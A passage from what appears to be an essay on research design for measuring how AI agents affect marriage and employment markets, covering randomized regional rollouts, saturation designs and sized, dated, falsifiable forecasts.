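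A company that cannot launch AI agents everywhere at once could randomize the order of regions. A public employment service could use a saturation design that leaves some regions without agents for at least a year, but it would have to assign the regions before agents became widely available elsewhere. A delay of a year or two would be too short to observe most weddings, so researchers studying marriage would need to follow the same regions for much longer.

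**Predictions with sizes and dates.** Hergovich and Ortega predicted only the direction of each change, so almost any rise in interracial marriage could support their prediction. The predictions in the marriage example would be easier to prove wrong. If agents handled 60% of new marriages in some states and 40% in others by 2036, the share of couples with different levels of education should have changed by about 0.8 percentage points more, in either direction, in the first group of states. A 5-point difference that began only after agents spread would show that the forecast was badly wrong.

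For jobs, a forecaster could predict that, in any trial reporting by the end of 2029, agents will raise employment less than half as much where 90% of job seekers have them as where 25% do. Each prediction should include a probability and name the dataset that will settle it. Forecasters would do best to publish these predictions before the next major model release. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology reported a surge of interest in its thesis after the release of GPT-5, and questioned how reliable people's evidence could be if one product changed their view of where AI was heading.
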